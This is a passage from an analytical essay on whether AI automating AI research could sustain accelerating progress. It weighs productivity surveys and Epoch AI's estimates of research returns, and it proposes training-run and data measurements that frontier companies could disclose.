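| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| Research effort grows tenfold a year | 32% | 9% |
| AI made engineers twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |

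The tenfold figure for efficiency is Ho's guess, which includes gains from better data. If that guess is right, automated researchers must keep improving data as people have for the loop to pass the test. The 2.5-fold figure is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for pretraining at the largest scales. The tenfold growth in research effort is hypothetical, but OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

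Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. Staff surveys are poor evidence in any case. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

However, 9% is an average over a period in which the gains were growing. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 17% per point, already above the threshold. I think the calibration shows that the loop could be on either side of the threshold.

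Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the same model but is more sceptical, concluding that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. With Cunningham and colleagues' other values, that would mean AI had made research only about 30% to 60% more productive over those 16 points. Naam still expects very rapid progress, but argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. He wrote in September, before METR's assessment, that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. That claim now has to be read more narrowly, because progress at Anthropic has probably accelerated, though nobody has shown that it would keep accelerating on fixed chips.

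One doubling is also not enough to establish that the gains compound, because a one-off gain from adopting coding agents would have looked much the same so far. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the gains do compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### Why past data can't settle it

Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Ho and Whitfill argued that the historical record is too weak to show whether r is above 1. Counts of papers leave out work in other fields, and counts of staff and chips at AI companies leave out academic research. For output, they had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

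Their estimate of r from OpenAI's inputs depends heavily on the model used. They put yearly growth, in natural logarithms, at 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. With compute weighted at two-thirds and staff at one-third, research input grew by about 1.15 a year, which makes r about 0.96. But if chips are fixed, only the staff third of the input can grow with AI labour, so the effective r falls to about 0.32. Their higher estimates from paper counts also fall below 1 under this assumption.

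They proposed three experiments instead. One would measure how much software progress comes from data. Another would give researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and compare how much they discover. The third would test whether methods found at small scale still work in larger training runs. Only a few companies could afford to run the third at full scale, and an experiment can't correct a badly chosen model of how research works.

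### What the totals hide

A doubled pace on a capability index could have several causes. In this invented example, a company starts at 10 points a year and reaches 20 in three different ways:

| | Months per generation | Points from algorithms | Points from data | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Shorter cycles | 3 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Better algorithms | 6 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
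| Better data | 6 | 3 | 7 | 20 |

The index can't distinguish the last three rows, but the gains they describe have different limits. Shorter cycles stop helping once training runs reach their minimum length, and gains from data last only if the company can keep producing better data without human experts. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's public report gives no separate figures for the stages of model training.

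A comparison of two periods also can't detect a slowdown that was equally large in both. If making data had always doubled the time research took, the pace would still have risen by a factor of 1.9. A data shortage would show up first in hard-to-check work, which the index mostly leaves out.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is good evidence about the near future, but a twofold speed-up hardly tests the limits on training time, because at twice the pace of software progress the best run length would still be about 166 days, longer than leading runs seem to take.

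OpenAI's security restrictions in August were a small test of what happens when a company has to hold back one model. The computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, but the figures don't show how much the restrictions delayed the next Astra model.

### Measurements that would help

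Companies could separate these explanations with records they probably already keep:

| Measurement | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Start date and length of each large training run | Are generations getting shorter, and how close are they to a minimum? |
| Time from a discovery to its use in a model that does research | How much delay comes from testing and deployment? |
| Share of training data made by AI, for each stage of training | Is AI replacing human data or adding to it? |
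| Compute spent making and checking that data | Is the cost of data growing faster than software improves? |
| Gains on a frozen dataset compared with gains on new data | How much progress comes from algorithms alone? |
| Gains from retraining compared with further post-training | How much progress has to wait for a new base model? |

The frozen-data comparison needs four sets of training runs, one for each combination of old or new algorithms with old or new data. Suppose the old algorithms, trained on the old data, need 100 units of compute to reach a certain score. New algorithms alone cut this to 50, new data alone to 20, and both together to 10. Algorithms then account for a twofold gain and data for a fivefold one. If both together cut it to 5, part of the gain would depend on having the two at once, so the gain could not be simply split between them. The company would also have to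 count the compute it used to make the new data. Patel and Han's experiment uses a similar design, but without access to a leading company's private data.

Existing proposals for disclosure cover some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measures: how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. The third could show how much compute goes to making data if Anthropic reported that separately. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to disclose their spending on data, experiments and inference; the training compute of models since 2024; and the share of technical advances that AI produced. They also suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

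Commercial secrecy is the main obstacle to publishing run lengths and data recipes, which could help competitors. Companies could publish the figures after a delay, or report only ratios, such as this year's average run length relative to last year's. They could also let outside evaluators see the full records, as Anthropic did with METR, but agree beforehand which conclusions about data and training time the evaluators may publish.
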